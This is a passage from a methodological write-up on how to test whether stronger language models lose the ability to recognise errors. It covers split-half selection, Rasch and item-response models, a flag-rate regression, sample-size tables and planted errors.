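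The usual remedy is to match questions using half of the attempts and take the measurements from the other half. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used this method in *The Illusion of Robustness* to study how irrelevant text affects models. They put thousands of meaningless words before each question and looked for the tenth of questions on which a model's accuracy fell the most. For GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy on those questions fell by an average of 16.9 points when the same answers were used for both selection and measurement, but by 5.3 points when the researchers selected questions using one half of the answers and measured the fall on the other. They also swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits, so that all the answers were used.

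Splitting the attempts removes the bias from the measurement, but it doesn't make the two sets of questions equally difficult. In the example, the second half would show success rates of 68% and 74%, which at least exposes the mismatch. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch after matching groups of models on one half of the data and comparing them on the other. The selected groups were still slightly more capable than their matches, and adjusting for this reduced one estimated gain from 1.95 to 0.84 extra right answers per 100.

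Researchers can correct the observed rates with the formula before matching. In this example, they would pair questions the weak model got right 70% of the time with questions the strong model got right about 63% of the time. They should then adjust for any difference that remains in the second half.

### A common scale for models and questions

Item response theory is a method that test developers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

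log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty.

The chance of a right answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty and 73% if ability is one unit higher. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies this model to language models instead of human test takers.

When two test takers answer the same question, subtracting one's log-odds of answering correctly from the other's cancels the question's difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this to compare a model's ability in different languages on translations of the same question.

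Hofmann and colleagues used a version with a second number for each question:

log-odds of a right answer = steepness × (ability − difficulty).

On a steep question, a small increase in ability greatly improves the chance of success. Psychologists call this steepness "discrimination", which is unrelated to how well confidence ranks answers. Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and steepness from the results of 102 other models, then used those estimates to score the checkpoints. A study of error recognition should also take its difficulty estimates from other models. Otherwise, one unlucky answer could both make a question look harder and count as an error on it.

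Many questions with low steepness turned out to be mislabelled, so steepness can help with the audit. But *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that when success on a question is only weakly related to the total score, the question may test something different from the rest of the benchmark.

Researchers disagree about whether one difficulty scale is enough. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that, on each of four benchmarks, broadly the same questions were hard for the 20 models tested. Each model succeeded on most questions up to some level of difficulty and failed on most beyond it, and that level was higher for stronger models. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) instead describes each model by several separate abilities. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than either that approach or a single scale for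 all six of their benchmarks. One scale per subject is therefore a sensible starting point.

The pattern in *Zipbench* also limits which models researchers can compare on the same questions. In the Rasch model, if two models are three units apart, the stronger one has a 95% chance of answering correctly on questions where the weaker one has a 50% chance, so there will be few questions that both models often get wrong. Models of neighbouring sizes, or neighbouring checkpoints, have many more such questions in common.

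A scale also can't rank questions that are too hard for every model used to build it, because, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, they all get the same maximum difficulty. These questions could account for many of the strongest model's remaining errors and many of the wrong answer keys, so the scale should include results from models at least as strong as the strongest one under test.

### The difficulty of judging an answer

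The same method can estimate how hard an answer is to judge, which isn't the same as how hard the question is to answer. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 small open models grade students' answers to science questions. In their model,

log-odds of a right grade = grader's ability − difficulty of judging the answer + the grader's adjustment for that question.

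Splitting the students' answers in half gave two estimates of the graders' ability that correlated at over 0.99. Splitting the graders in half gave two estimates of the answers' difficulty that correlated at about 0.79. The difficulty of an individual answer is therefore much less certain, at least with so few graders.

Cong and colleagues also report that accuracy fell on the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, to 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 2% for Llama 3.1 8B. With five possible grades, random guessing would score 20%. Part of this drop must come from selection, because the researchers used the same grades to decide which answers were hardest and to measure accuracy on them. Estimating difficulty from half of the graders and measuring accuracy against the other half's grades would avoid this selection effect.

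### A regression model for flags

A single regression can separate most of the explanations. Let "wrong" be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. D is the difficulty of the question, W the writer's capability and C the checker's capability. S is 1 when a model checks its own answer and 0 otherwise. Then

log-odds of a flag = a₀ + a₁D + a₂W + a₃C + a₄S + a₅SC + wrong × (b₀ + b₁D + b₂W + b₃C + b₄S + b₅SC).

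The bracketed part disappears when the answer is right, so the a terms describe false alarms. The b terms describe how much more readily a checker flags wrong answers than right ones.

The coefficient a₃ measures the effect of a change in threshold. If it is −1, one extra unit of checker capability lowers a false-alarm rate of 5% to 1.9% and a flag rate of 60% to 36%. The checker then flags much less often but separates right from wrong as well as before.

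A real loss of error recognition would appear in b₃, the interaction between correctness and the checker's capability at fixed difficulty. If b₃ is −0.5 and a₃ is zero, the flag rate falls from 60% to 48% while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

When models check only their own answers, W and C are equal, so a study can measure only the sum b₂ + b₃ + b₅, not b₃ by itself. In the invented crossed table, where the flag rate for self-checking fell from 60% to 50%, assuming a constant false-alarm rate gives a b₃ of about +0.9 and a b₂ of about −1.3. The sum is −0.4, which looks like a decline in checking ability even though the stronger model is the better checker.

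The regression should also include a separate adjustment for each question, answer, writer and checker, so that many verdicts on one answer don't count as independent evidence. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) fits a regression of this kind to find out what helps a language model solve the same maths problem in different languages. It includes separate adjustments for the language model, its family, the language and the problem template.

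Two models aren't enough to estimate b₃, however many answers they check, because they may differ in many ways besides capability. The study needs at least five or six model sizes, preferably from more than one family, or a long series of checkpoints. The researchers should measure capability on separate questions and fit the regression twice. D would be the question's difficulty on the common scale in the first fit and the writer's own failure rate on that question in the second.

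A change in threshold can still look like a change in b₃ if a model's doubt varies more among its wrong answers than among its right ones. Repeating the fit with several confidence cut-offs would reveal this.

### How many errors the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

errors per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

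For the correction rates of 17% and 28% in Li's study, that is about 210 errors from each model. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30, so the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of that size. The table gives the number of questions a model has to answer to produce enough errors:

| Rates to tell apart | Errors per model | Questions at 94% accuracy | Questions at 98% accuracy |
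|---|---|---|---|
| 57% and 82% (Li's flag rates) | 50 | 840 | 2,500 |
| 17% and 28% (Li's correction rates) | 210 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 6,400 | 19,200 |

Wrong answer keys add to the reviewers' work. If a model is 98% accurate and 3% of the keys are wrong, 10,500 questions produce about 210 real errors and about 310 correct answers marked as errors, and reviewers have to examine them all.

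Sampling each question many times doesn't replace having more questions. If a model gives ten wrong answers to one question and the verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.5, those ten verdicts provide about as much information as two independent ones.

A study of this size is feasible. Five models answering 10,500 questions 40 times each would produce 2.1 million answers, about half as many as Zhou and colleagues collected.

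Researchers could also use harder questions. If the strong model answers 70% of them correctly, 700 questions would produce about 210 errors, and reviewers could check the answer key for every question. To avoid selecting for confident mistakes, the researchers would have to choose questions by their difficulty for other models, not by whether the strong model had failed them. The results would apply to errors on hard questions, which may differ from a strong model's occasional errors on easy ones.

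Testing for a general loss of the ability to recognise errors requires fewer errors from the strongest model than the table suggests. If stronger checkers have lost some of this ability, they should also miss more of the errors that weaker models make, and those are plentiful. Only the tests for more plausible errors and for blindness to errors in a model's own work depend on the strongest model's mistakes.

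### Planted errors

Li suggests inserting artificial errors to get as large a sample as the study needs. A researcher can take a correct solution, change one step and the later steps that depend on it, and show the result to every checker, so that they all judge the same errors.

The difficulty is that planted errors may be much easier to spot than natural ones. The small models in Tsui's experiments fixed far more planted errors than their own. A planted error often clashes with the text around it, while the model's own checks have already missed any natural error that remains.

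Planting errors can also produce wrong answer keys. One part of RM-Bench, a test of models that judge replies, pairs a GPT-4o reply with a version containing inserted factual errors. In the hardest pairs, the correct reply is short and the flawed one is detailed. Land and Bikel's method marked 32% of these pairs as probably mislabelled, and they suggest that the short reply's lack of detail can outweigh the inserted error.

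Planted errors are therefore most useful for comparing checkers. They can't show whether a stronger writer's errors are more plausible, because the researchers wrote the errors. If the same test included natural errors, researchers could estimate how hard each kind is to judge, as Cong and colleagues did for students' answers. The researchers could then keep only the planted errors that are as hard to judge as natural ones.

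### What each result would mean

More than one of these results could appear in the same study. The regression would then estimate how much each explanation contributes, except for bad keys. Researchers can measure the effect of bad keys by fitting the regression before and after the audit.

| Result as models become more capable | Explanation it supports | Sign in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| The flag rate and the false-alarm rate fall together, and checkers separate right from wrong as well as before | Threshold shift | a₃ is negative and b₃ is near zero |
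| The overall flag rate falls, but not among errors on equally difficult questions | Harder mix of errors | b₁ is negative, while b₂, b₃ and b₅ are near zero |
| On the same questions, weak and strong checkers both flag fewer of the stronger writer's errors, without a matching fall in false alarms | More plausible errors | b₂ is negative |
| The fall shrinks or disappears after reviewers correct the answer key | Bad keys | Negative b terms move towards zero after the audit |
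| Models flag fewer of their own errors than equally capable checkers do, and the gap grows | Growing blindness to their own work | b₅ is negative |
| Stronger checkers are worse at telling the same wrong answers from right ones, even when another model wrote them | General loss of error recognition | b₃ is negative |
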